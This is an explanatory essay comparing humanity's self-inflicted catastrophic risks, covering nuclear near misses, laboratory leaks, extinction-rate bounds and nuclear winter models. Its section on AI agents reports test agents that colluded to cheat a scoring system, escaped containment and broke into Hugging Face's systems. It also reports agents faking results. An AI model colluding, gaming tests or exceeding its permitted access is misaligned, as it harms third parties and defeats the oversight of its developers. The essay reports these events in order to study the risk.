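# Comparing the catastrophic risks humanity creates through technology, and how they are governed

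## What counts as a self-inflicted global catastrophic risk

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does serious harm to humanity worldwide. Examples include large asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions, nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change and a loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence. An existential risk is the risk of something worse, either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. For most of history, dangers on this scale came from nature. Since the first nuclear weapons, people have added several of their own, which researchers call self-inflicted or anthropogenic risks. They result from what people do, whether on purpose, by accident or through the combined effect of many ordinary actions.

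*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) traces concern about global catastrophe to the atomic scientists of the 1940s, but the terms for it only to the 2000s. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in 2002, and a book that he and Milan Ćirković edited in 2008 brought "global catastrophic risk" into use. Researchers still disagree about which events the two terms cover.

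### How bad is bad enough

Bostrom and Ćirković described the scale of a global catastrophe with two reference points, given on the *Global Catastrophic Risks* page of the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed Oxford research centre. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, is too small to count. One that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, counts even if some region escapes unharmed. They saw no need for a precise line between the two, but later writers used the higher point as the threshold. *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2009) gave the definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion, and *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) calls that version the most widely used in the field.

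Ten million people is about one in 800 of those now alive. In 2016, the Global Challenges Foundation, a non-profit, set a much higher threshold, the death of at least 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. Forecasting tournaments also use a 10% threshold, with a time limit of a few years. In 2022, Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed 25%, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, because they wanted a threshold that no catastrophe in recorded history had reached.

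Whether Covid-19 counts as a global catastrophe depends on the threshold and the death toll used. Sundaram and Mani give a toll of 7 million, with upper estimates of 20 million. The upper figure passes the 10-million mark, but both fall far short of 10% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza also fails the 10% test, since its highest estimate, 100 million dead, is 5.4% of the people then alive. The Black Death probably passes, though it is hard to say by how much. Sundaram and Mani put its toll above half of the world's population, which looks more like a high estimate for Europe; a common figure for the world is about a tenth.

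The time limit in a definition matters as much as the percentage of people killed. If heat, hunger and disease caused by a warming climate killed a tenth of humanity over eighty years, that would meet a test that requires only 10% deaths, but not one that also requires the deaths to occur within a few years. Sundaram and Mani criticize a well-known definition of global catastrophic biological risks for covering only "sudden" disasters, which excludes, for instance, a slow chronic disease that spreads from person to person.

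The United States Congress defined global catastrophic risk without a numerical threshold. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, enacted as part of a defence authorisation act, defines it as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". This wording, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, leaves officials to judge what is significant. The Act also defines "existential risk" more narrowly than philosophers do, as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Bostrom's definition includes any outcome that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth, so a worldwide dictatorship that never ended would meet his definition but not the Act's.

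One argument for the narrow reading is that the broad one requires defining humanity's potential. Critics object that Bostrom's picture of a good future owes a lot to transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow their biological limits. Partly for this reason, Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *The Era of Global Risk*, suggest keeping extinction risk and existential risk separate. The 10% threshold is probably the most workable definition for comparing dangers, since a modeller can apply it to both a war and a virus, though nobody claims the number itself is special.

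### Natural, self-inflicted and mixed

In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh divides risks into exogenous ones, which are broadly unrelated to human activity, and endogenous ones, which human activity causes or is closely tied to. Asteroids, super-eruptions and nearby exploding stars are exogenous. The distinction matters because a new weapon or laboratory technique can change the odds of a catastrophe within a few years, while an asteroid is no more likely to strike this decade than last. In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, assessed six global threats for the US government. It concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, with supervolcanoes and asteroids as the exceptions.

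Some risks are partly natural and partly self-inflicted. A virus that jumps from a wild animal to a farmer is natural in origin, but aircraft can carry it to five continents in a week, and crowded cities help it spread. ÓhÉigeartaigh classes natural pandemics as endogenous threats because their spread depends so heavily on contact among people and between people and their environment, though "mixed" seems a more accurate label. Some researchers go further and doubt that any global catastrophe is purely natural, because they think a society's vulnerability matters more than the event that triggers the damage.

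Self-inflicted risks have three kinds of cause, two of which are deliberate use and accident. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is an example of deliberate use. It tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and carried out attacks with nerve agents, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that it aimed to kill everyone on Earth except several thousand of its own members. An accident could happen if a technician unknowingly caught a virus that a laboratory had modified for study, and started an outbreak.

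The remaining cause is systemic accumulation, and climate change is the standard example. No single commuter, farmer or power company causes it, and most of them intend no harm. Researchers have paid less attention to this kind of cause. In "Beyond 'Error and Terror'", a chapter in Beard and colleagues' book, Natalie Jones argues that the field has focused too much on individuals and institutions as the agents of risk and too little on the political and economic systems around them.

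The division matters because the remedies differ. Police work and deterrence can stop an attacker but do not prevent laboratory leaks, and better laboratory safety does not reduce carbon dioxide emissions, which involve neither an attacker nor an accident. A single technology can also belong under more than one heading. Nuclear war could follow from a leader's decision or a false alarm, and an arms race that no government planned could make either more likely.

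### The main risks

ÓhÉigeartaigh considers crop failure the most credible way that nuclear war could lead to a global catastrophe. Smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and dim the sunlight for years, causing crops to fail far from the fighting. States held about 12,500 warheads in 2023, down from a peak of more than 70,000 in the 1980s.

An engineered pandemic would begin with a virus or other agent that people had made more dangerous than those found in nature. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1975, bans biological weapons, but leading states have run large programmes in the past. Biotechnology is getting cheaper and easier to use, which may eventually allow small groups to cause a catastrophe.

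Advanced AI could contribute to a catastrophe in several ways. People might use it to fight more destructive wars, or it might speed up risky research in fields such as biology until governments cannot keep up. Researchers connect extinction most directly with a loss of control, in which a system plans better than its makers, treats their oversight as an obstacle and is indifferent to their survival. Many prominent scientists consider this highly unlikely.

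Extreme climate change means warming well above the central projections. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, puts the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 2.5 to 4 °C. Extreme warming would require high emissions, a climate more sensitive than this range suggests, or feedbacks such as methane escaping from thawing permafrost.

Ozone loss is the danger that governments have gone furthest towards solving. Chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the high-altitude ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Countries have phased out nearly all production of these gases under the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

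Mirror life does not exist yet. Many of the molecules of life could take a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known organisms share the same pattern of handedness. A mirror bacterium would have the reverse pattern. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards creating mirror bacteria, because the bacteria would probably resist predators and evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

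Solar geoengineering is a proposed response to climate change that carries global risks of its own. It would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. If the spraying stopped suddenly while greenhouse gas levels were still high, much of the warming it had held back would arrive within years.

Lists of these risks differ. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covered AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Another report, for 2026, adds biodiversity loss and narrows AI to its use in military decisions, according to the Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025). RAND has no separate entries for ozone loss, mirror life or solar geoengineering, but they are useful in a comparison because states addressed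 ozone loss with a treaty that worked, and people could still decide never to create mirror life or carry out large-scale geoengineering.

### Severity and controllability

Severity, strictly speaking, is how much harm a catastrophe would do if it happened. A ranking of risks must also consider likelihood, so the severity axis here covers the catastrophe's probability, the deaths it would cause, and the chance of recovery afterwards. Analysts often multiply probability by harm to get a single figure, but this hides important differences between risks. A 1% chance of losing 800 million people and a 0.1% chance of losing all 8 billion both come to 8 million expected deaths, but the first disaster would leave nine-tenths of humanity to rebuild. Congress seems to have recognized this problem, since the U.S. Code requires separate estimates of each threat's likelihood and consequences wherever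 these are feasible and credible.

Of the three parts, recovery is the hardest to assess. It depends on what survives besides people (farmland, seed, working institutions, technical knowledge) and on what happens next. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but expects it would badly weaken humanity's ability to deal with further threats. How much weight to give recovery is partly an ethical question. Longtermists, who give great moral importance to future generations, regard an unrecoverable catastrophe as far worse than a recoverable one with nearly the same death toll. Critics answer that this approach draws attention away from people suffering catastrophes now. Published estimates of the probability of the same risk can differ greatly.

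Controllability is how far action can lower a risk. It depends technically on whether anyone knows how to remove the danger, and politically on whether the people who would have to act can agree to do so and trust one another to keep the agreement. Often one of these is much harder than the other. Engineers know how to dismantle a nuclear warhead, but no nuclear power wants to be the only one doing it. Advanced AI poses a technical problem, because nobody has a proven method for making a system more capable than its designers reliably share their aims, and competition among companies and states adds a political one. Ozone loss was fairly tractable both technically and politically once manufacturers had substitutes for the chemicals that caused it.

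People can also act against a risk at different stages. In 2020, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues described three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and surviving it if the response fails. A risk that is nearly impossible to prevent may still be controllable at a later layer. Food stocks, for example, would reduce the number of people who starve after a nuclear war, even though they would not make the war less likely.

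### Risks that last and risks that pass

Neither axis captures how a risk depends on time. People face a state risk for as long as they remain in a dangerous condition, while a transition risk comes from going through a change once. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Living with nuclear arsenals is a state risk because each year brings another chance of war. The arrival of AI that surpasses human abilities is the usual example of a transition risk, because if it goes well the danger is largely over.

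A small yearly state risk adds up. If the chance of catastrophe is *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For illustration, a yearly risk of 1% comes to just under 10% over ten years and 63% over a century. A yearly risk of 0.1% comes to 9.5% over a century. With any constant yearly risk, however small, the total approaches 100% over time, and the only way to prevent this is to keep reducing the yearly risk. If it starts at 1% and halves every decade, the total never passes 19%.

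There is always a reason to end a state risk early, but whether to delay a risky transition depends on the case. Delay may give people time to prepare, or it may only let more competitors catch up.

The same entry associates state risks with nature and transition risks with human activity, and infers that most existential risk comes from moving into new conditions. This division looks too neat, since nuclear arsenals are human-made but pose a state risk. Engineered pandemics could become one too once the methods are so widely known that the danger never goes away. AI fits the transition model only if the change happens once; if many groups can build dangerous systems year after year, it will be a state risk too.

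### What kinds of evidence there are

ÓhÉigeartaigh names three obstacles to quantifying these risks: some of the events are extremely rare, others have no precedent, and several dangers may interact. No single kind of evidence overcomes all three. The historical record shows what has gone wrong and how close some crises came to disaster, but it doesn't cover new technologies, and it couldn't include a catastrophe that killed everyone because no one would have survived to record it. Physical and biological models can estimate the damage from an event that has never happened, provided that their assumptions about smoke, infection or warming hold. Experiments and capability tests can establish what a pathogen or an AI system does under controlled conditions, but only at a scale far below a catastrophe.

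Forecasts are the only direct source of probabilities for unprecedented events, and they rest on judgement. Theory and laboratory games help to explain why people who would all gain from safety still fail to provide it, although a game played for small sums differs greatly from a nuclear crisis. Case histories of arms control and pollution treaties show how particular agreements came about, but usually too many causes were at work to isolate one. Comparisons across many treaties can separate typical results from lucky ones, but few of the treaties compared deal with anything that could kill a tenth of humanity. Arguments by analogy apply lessons from one risk to another, and they are reliable only to the extent that the two risks are alike.

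## Survival, near misses and accidents in the historical record

Humanity has not died out, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Both facts limit how high the risks can plausibly have been, but the limits differ greatly because the first record covers about 200,000 years and the second only 81.

### Two hundred thousand years of survival

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could be, given how long humans have survived. It assumes a constant risk over time, which fits the fossil record of many animals fairly well. If the extinction rate is *μ* a year, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). The oldest widely accepted fossils of modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so *t* is roughly 200,000. The chance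 of surviving that long is about 10% if the yearly risk is 1 in 87,000, and less than one in a million if it is 1 in 14,000.

A natural extinction risk above 1 in 14,000 a year is therefore very hard to reconcile with the survival of the species, and one above 1 in 87,000 looks unlikely. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about 2 million years ago, lowers the second figure to 1 in 870,000. The method does not rely on a list of hazards, so it covers natural dangers that nobody has thought of. The 10% is the chance of such a long record if the risk were 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the risk is that high, which also depends on what one believed before looking at the record.

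A deeper objection is that only survivors can examine their own past. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the resulting bias with a toy model in which a catastrophe has probability *P* and people survive it with probability *Q*. Among worlds that still have people, the share with a catastrophe in their past is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, half of all worlds suffer the catastrophe, but only 9% of the worlds that still have people have one in their past. Anyone who estimated the risk from that history would underestimate it by a factor of more than five.

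Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that this bias exists but argue that it is small in their case, because the length of the record is informative as well as the fact of survival. If the true risk of extinction had been 1 in 1,000 a year and a species normally needed a million years to develop science, nearly every such species would die out first. The few that did produce scientists would have done so unusually fast, typically within about a thousand years. Humanity's history before science was much longer than that, which is evidence that the risk was lower. In the simplest of the paper's four models, correcting for the bias loosens the bounds by a factor of less than two, however slowly science tends to develop.

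The reply fails if a species must exist for some minimum time, say 195,000 years, before it can develop science. Every species with scientists would then have a record at least that long, whatever the risk, so the record's length would not be evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a minimum implausible because it requires near-certainty that no group of humans could have developed faster. They note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Other mammals probably provide a better check, since their extinctions have little to do with whether humans are around to count them. A high estimate of the extinction rate for a typical mammal species is 1.8 per million years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year, which is consistent with the bounds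 for humans.

All of this applies only to extinction. A species could survive for 200,000 years despite many disasters that each killed a tenth of its members, so the record of survival sets no comparable limit on the risk of global catastrophes.

The calculation also sets no limit on new dangers, because it holds only for risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 0.04% of the period. To illustrate, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of war in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their loosest bound on the natural risk. The one-in-a-thousand figure is a supposition, but the previous 200,000 years provide no evidence against it.

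The bound is still somewhat useful for risks with both natural and human causes. Anyone who claims that a naturally emerging disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each year must explain how modern travel and crowding raised that risk to at least 14 times its earlier level.

### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

The same arithmetic applies to nuclear war, though the record is much shorter. If the risk has been 1% a year since 1945, the chance of going 81 years without a nuclear war is 0.99⁸¹, or 44%. At 3% a year, it is about 8%.

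| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance of at least one war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.3% | 78% | 26% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3% | 8% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.02% | over 99.9% |

The years without a catastrophe practically rule out a risk of 10% a year and are evidence against one of 3%. They barely distinguish 1% from 0.1%, since such a record is only about twice as likely at the lower rate. If the rate stays the same, the chance of a catastrophe in the next century is about 63% at 1% a year and about 10% at 0.1%.

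The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman put the risk of a full-scale nuclear war at 1% a year, within a range of roughly 0.3% to 3%, in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020), a submission to a study that Congress had ordered. He ruled out 10% using the calculation above, counting 60 years of mutual deterrence. He ruled out 0.1% because it would mean that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a war, which he found too optimistic, as did most of the thousand or so people he had informally polled. That is a judgement about politics which the years without such a war do not support, so any evidence for a lower bound has to come from elsewhere.

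The constant rate is also a simplification, because the danger in 1962 was clearly far higher than in an ordinary year. The future average depends on how often such crises recur. Starting the count in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, changes the result little. At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of 77 years without nuclear war is 46%. Survivorship bias matters less here than it does for extinction, because most nuclear wars would leave many survivors who knew that one had happened.

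### Nuclear near misses

Occasions when a war almost started are another possible source of evidence. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the British institute Chatham House, examined 13 cases between 1962 and 2002. Three date from October 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba to force the removal of Soviet missiles.

On 27 October American ships dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. Their crews did not know that it carried nuclear torpedoes. Washington had told Moscow about the charges, but nobody had told the submarine's crew. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, was out of contact with his superiors and thought that war might already have begun. According to a member of the crew, he wanted to fire. Three officers had to agree to a launch, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to wait for orders. On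 the same day an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The fighters that went to escort it home carried nuclear missiles, which a pilot could physically fire without anyone else's consent.

People at the centre of the crisis disagreed about how dangerous it was. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the chance of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, recalled no real risk. Hellman points out that the Americans did not know at the time about the torpedoes or about the battlefield nuclear weapons that Soviet forces had in Cuba. Many of Kennedy's advisers initially favoured invading. These facts are a good reason to distrust the lowest estimates, though the submarine story is disputed. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites other accounts in which Savitsky lost his temper but never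 came close to launching.

Several later cases were false alarms. In November 1979 data from a training exercise entered the American warning system and looked like a Soviet attack. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced a report of 2,200 incoming missiles, and the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about a minute from telling the president when he learned that no other warning system had detected them. On the night of 25 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Protocol required the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack. He thought five missiles were too few for a first strike, and the system could not pick out their trails, so he reported a false alarm, although he could not know whether he was right for another 15 to 20 minutes.

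Lewis and colleagues conclude from such cases that the world has been lucky, and that individuals often prevented disaster by disobeying procedure. Others see caution in the same history. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and judged that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had behaved responsibly and the incidents had not come close to war. The historian Francis Gavin takes a similar view in *How Dangerous?* (2020), writing that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since 1962.

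Counting incidents cannot settle the yearly risk of nuclear war, because that risk also depends on the chance that an incident leads to war, which is disputed. A long list of incidents is compatible with great danger, but also with safeguards that nearly always work. Baum and colleagues assembled a dataset of 60 events, including the nuclear attacks of 1945, and declined to rate how close each had come to war because experts disagree so much. Suppose there have been about 60 dangerous incidents and none led to war. If each had carried a risk of about 5%, that outcome would have had only a 5% chance, so higher risks per incident look unlikely. Spread over 81 years, 60 incidents at 5% each come to a little under 4% a year. The 81 years without nuclear war give almost the same upper limit without any list of incidents.

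How each incident was stopped is more informative than the number of incidents. In 1979 and 1980 the Americans could check the alarm against separate sensors, a safeguard that would probably work again. On B-59 the outcome seems to have depended heavily on who happened to be aboard. Petrov's case lies in between. Judging ambiguous data was part of his job, and Lewis and colleagues allow that a superior might have reached the same conclusion. But another officer might have followed the protocol. The false alarms are therefore partly reassuring in a way that 1962 is not, although it is less reassuring that the 1980 alarm came only seven months after the 1979 one.

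Secrecy makes the list of near misses unreliable. Petrov's alarm stayed secret for years, and Americans learned about the torpedoes only some forty years after the crisis. Little is publicly known about incidents in China or North Korea, and Lewis and colleagues warn that their cases may be a small part of the total. The list could also overstate the danger, because dramatic versions of an event are more likely to be retold. The most famous account of what happened on B-59 comes from one man's recollections.

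### Laboratory escapes and Aum Shinrikyo

The biological record includes actual releases as well as near misses. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) counts 70 reported accidents between 1901 and 2024, of which 56 led to cases in the wider community and 29 caused deaths. The paper defines accidents broadly. One of its main examples is a failure at Cutter Laboratories in California in 1955, when batches of polio vaccine contained live virus, leaving 164 people severely paralysed and 10 dead.

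One release probably started the influenza pandemic of 1977. In May of that year an H1N1 virus appeared in north-east China, then spread through the Soviet Union and around the world. H1N1 had not been seen in people since 1957. The new virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950, which suggests that it had been frozen, since two decades of undetected circulation would have produced many mutations. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* names a laboratory accident or an escape from a live-vaccine trial as the most likely origin. Many samples were also sensitive to temperature, a trait that vaccine researchers select for. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied an escape, and nobody has identified the source.

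The pandemic was mild, partly because the strain was weak and partly because older people had been exposed to related strains before 1957. Neither resulted from any precaution. According to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in April 1976 had urged extreme caution over live vaccines made from a different H1N1 strain, because they feared that the virus might spread. The danger remained in 2005, when a supplier sent laboratories in 18 countries test kits containing H2N2, an influenza subtype that had not circulated since 1968. Health authorities told the laboratories to destroy the samples, so that episode is a near miss in the strict sense.

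The deaths from the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk were more visible. Workers at a Soviet military plant, part of a weapons programme that the Biological Weapons Convention prohibited, removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours and blew anthrax spores over the area downwind. Official Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105. The outbreak ended on its own because anthrax rarely passes from person to person, but a similar leak of a contagious agent could have been much worse.

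Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, falsified medical records and refused to let independent scientists investigate. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident thirteen years later. Private firms have concealed accidents too. Dhawan and colleagues report that another manufacturer's polio vaccine caused 37 cases around the time of the Cutter failure, and that the report on them was kept from health authorities and the public. Seventy accidents in 123 years is therefore a minimum. The count also can't be converted into a risk per laboratory without knowing how many laboratories handled dangerous agents, and for how long. Still, the releases show more firmly than the nuclear near misses do that containment fails, repeatedly and in several countries, though they provide almost no evidence of how often a failure would involve a pathogen able to kill a tenth of humanity.

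The record of deliberate attacks is even thinner. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to commit mass killings, sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo in 1993. No safeguard caught the attack. It failed because the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have died. In 1995 the cult's members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. The cult had money and trained scientists, so its failure with anthrax is some evidence that biological weapons are harder to make than they look. But one group's failure with the techniques of the early 1990s is weak evidence that later groups would fail too.

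### AI agents that reached real systems

The historical record for advanced AI is short. The most serious documented incident took place in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous agent of unknown origin. Five days later, OpenAI identified the agents as its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

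Two outside groups, the AI evaluation organisation METR and the safety research group Redwood Research, then investigated and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were taking a test of hacking skill and were supposed to work in isolation. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat. They found a way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents took part. Earlier accounts had put the number at one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

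Nobody died, and Hugging Face's own defences caught the intrusion. But the barriers meant to keep the agents inside the test failed, and there had been warnings. OpenAI's technical report describes agents using an internal software store to communicate with one another in May, and compromising it in early July, which caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs, and that its agents also reached other outside systems. A near miss makes people safer only if somebody changes something afterwards, and in this case the smaller incidents did not prevent the larger one.

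Both companies said there was no malicious intent. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the firm's own analysis told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. This is only partly comforting, because researchers who worry about a loss of control generally expect a system to pursue an assigned goal past the limits its makers intended, rather than to act from malice. The July agents did exceed such limits, though at much lower stakes. The incident is good evidence that current containment can fail, but weak evidence about whether agents could defeat a determined effort to shut them down, since they did not face one.

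The record of capable AI agents is too short to give a base rate for catastrophe. If such agents had worked in laboratories for two years without one, the calculation used for nuclear war would rule out, at the same 5% level, only risks above 78% a year. Incidents are therefore almost the only historical evidence on AI risk, and most of the information about them comes from the firms involved. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 cases in which leading developers' agents did things their users had not wanted, escaped a test environment or faked results. Because these cases range from actual escapes to cheating, the total is not a count of near misses. It also depends on what developers notice and choose to publish.

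Even the independent investigation of the July attack had limits. Three people worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and OpenAI could redact their report, although they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that some matters remained undisclosed. The public learned of the attack early because the victim was another company, which announced it before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. When an agent misbehaves entirely inside its developer's systems, there is no outside victim to report it. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and examine their training data.

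## What physical and biological models say about the damage

No nuclear war, laboratory leak or AI incident has killed a tenth of humanity, so estimates of the damage such an event could do have to come from calculation. One of the earliest calculations concerned the end of life on Earth.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the fission bomb his colleagues were building might heat the air enough to fuse its nuclei, which would release more heat and might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller took the problem to Hans Bethe, head of the Manhattan Project's theoretical division, who soon decided that this could not happen. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton,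 another leader of the project, as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

In August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin gave the full argument in Los Alamos report LA-602. Very hot air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse and loses it when electrons radiate it away. A reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists assumed a rate close to the physical maximum and made the most dangerous assumption wherever else they were unsure. The loss still exceeded the gain at every temperature. The ratio of loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, was lowest at roughly 100 billion degrees, where it was about 1.6. To reach that temperature, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius,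 which would take more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material, compared with about six kilograms in the first bomb.

The report ended by calling for more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, ruled out igniting either the air or the oceans. They found that the oceans could burn only if they held about twenty times more deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, than they do and someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb.

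In 1954 the American test Castle Bravo exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. An error of that size would have eliminated the narrowest safety margin in LA-602, but the margin was that narrow only at a temperature no bomb could produce in a large enough volume of air. Theory could settle whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere because the answer stayed the same when physicists set every uncertain number to its most dangerous value, which is true of few other calculations of catastrophe.

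### Nuclear war: from burning cities to famine

The case for a nuclear winter is a much longer chain, running from fires and soot to dimmer sunlight, failed harvests and famine.

*Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock et al., 2007) describes how soot would rise after a war in which 100 Hiroshima-size bombs, together less than 0.03% of the explosive power in the world's arsenals, fell on subtropical cities. Black soot absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it, so the smoke rises high into the stratosphere, where no rain washes it out.

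Models differ on how long the soot stays there. In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), Mills and colleagues estimated that a similar war between India and Pakistan would produce about 5 million tonnes of soot. They calculated that 37% of it would remain after 8.7 years, a period called the e-folding time, which earlier studies had put at 4 to 6.5 years. After a decade, about 32% would still be aloft at the slowest of these rates and 8% at the fastest. The heated stratosphere would also lose 20–50% of its ozone over populated areas.

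Forest fires provide a partial check on the models. Smoke from large fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 warmed in the sun, rose into the stratosphere and circled the globe for months, much as the models predict. But each of those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the India–Pakistan scenario.

The best-known estimates of famine after a nuclear war come from a 2022 study by Lili Xia, Robock and colleagues. They fed temperature, rainfall and sunlight from a climate model into models of four major crops and of ocean fishing. Peak cooling over farmland ranged from 1.5 °C in the smallest war to 14.8 °C in the largest. For comparison, the world was about 5 °C cooler than today in the last ice age. Calories from the crops fell by 7% in the smallest war, by up to 50% in the largest India–Pakistan war, and by about 90% after a war between the United States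 and Russia. The table gives four of their six scenarios, for a world population of 6.7 billion.

| War | Weapons used | Soot in the upper atmosphere | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 million tonnes | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 million tonnes | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
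| United States and allies–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 million tonnes | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last column depends on assumptions about people as well as the weather. Xia and colleagues assumed that all international trade in food stops, that stored food runs out in the first year, and that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals. Each country then gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many of its people as possible and nothing to the rest. If the world instead shared its food equally, wasted none at home and ate all the grain now grown for animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. Sharing could not save most people after the largest war, because world food supplies would fall by more than three-quarters. In the smallest war, it is hard to tell how much of the hunger comes from the cooling, because ending trade without any war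 would leave about 5% of people, some 350 million, without enough food grown in their own countries.

The larger regional war scenarios also seem to assume too much firepower. India and Pakistan had roughly 350 warheads between them in 2025, and analysts put most of these well below 100 kilotons. The finding that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between the two therefore depends on arsenals they do not yet have. The models leave out other factors that could make the outcome better or worse. Farmers might switch to hardier crops, and people might grow seaweed or mushrooms, but a shortage of fuel and fertiliser would reduce the harvest.

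### The dispute over soot

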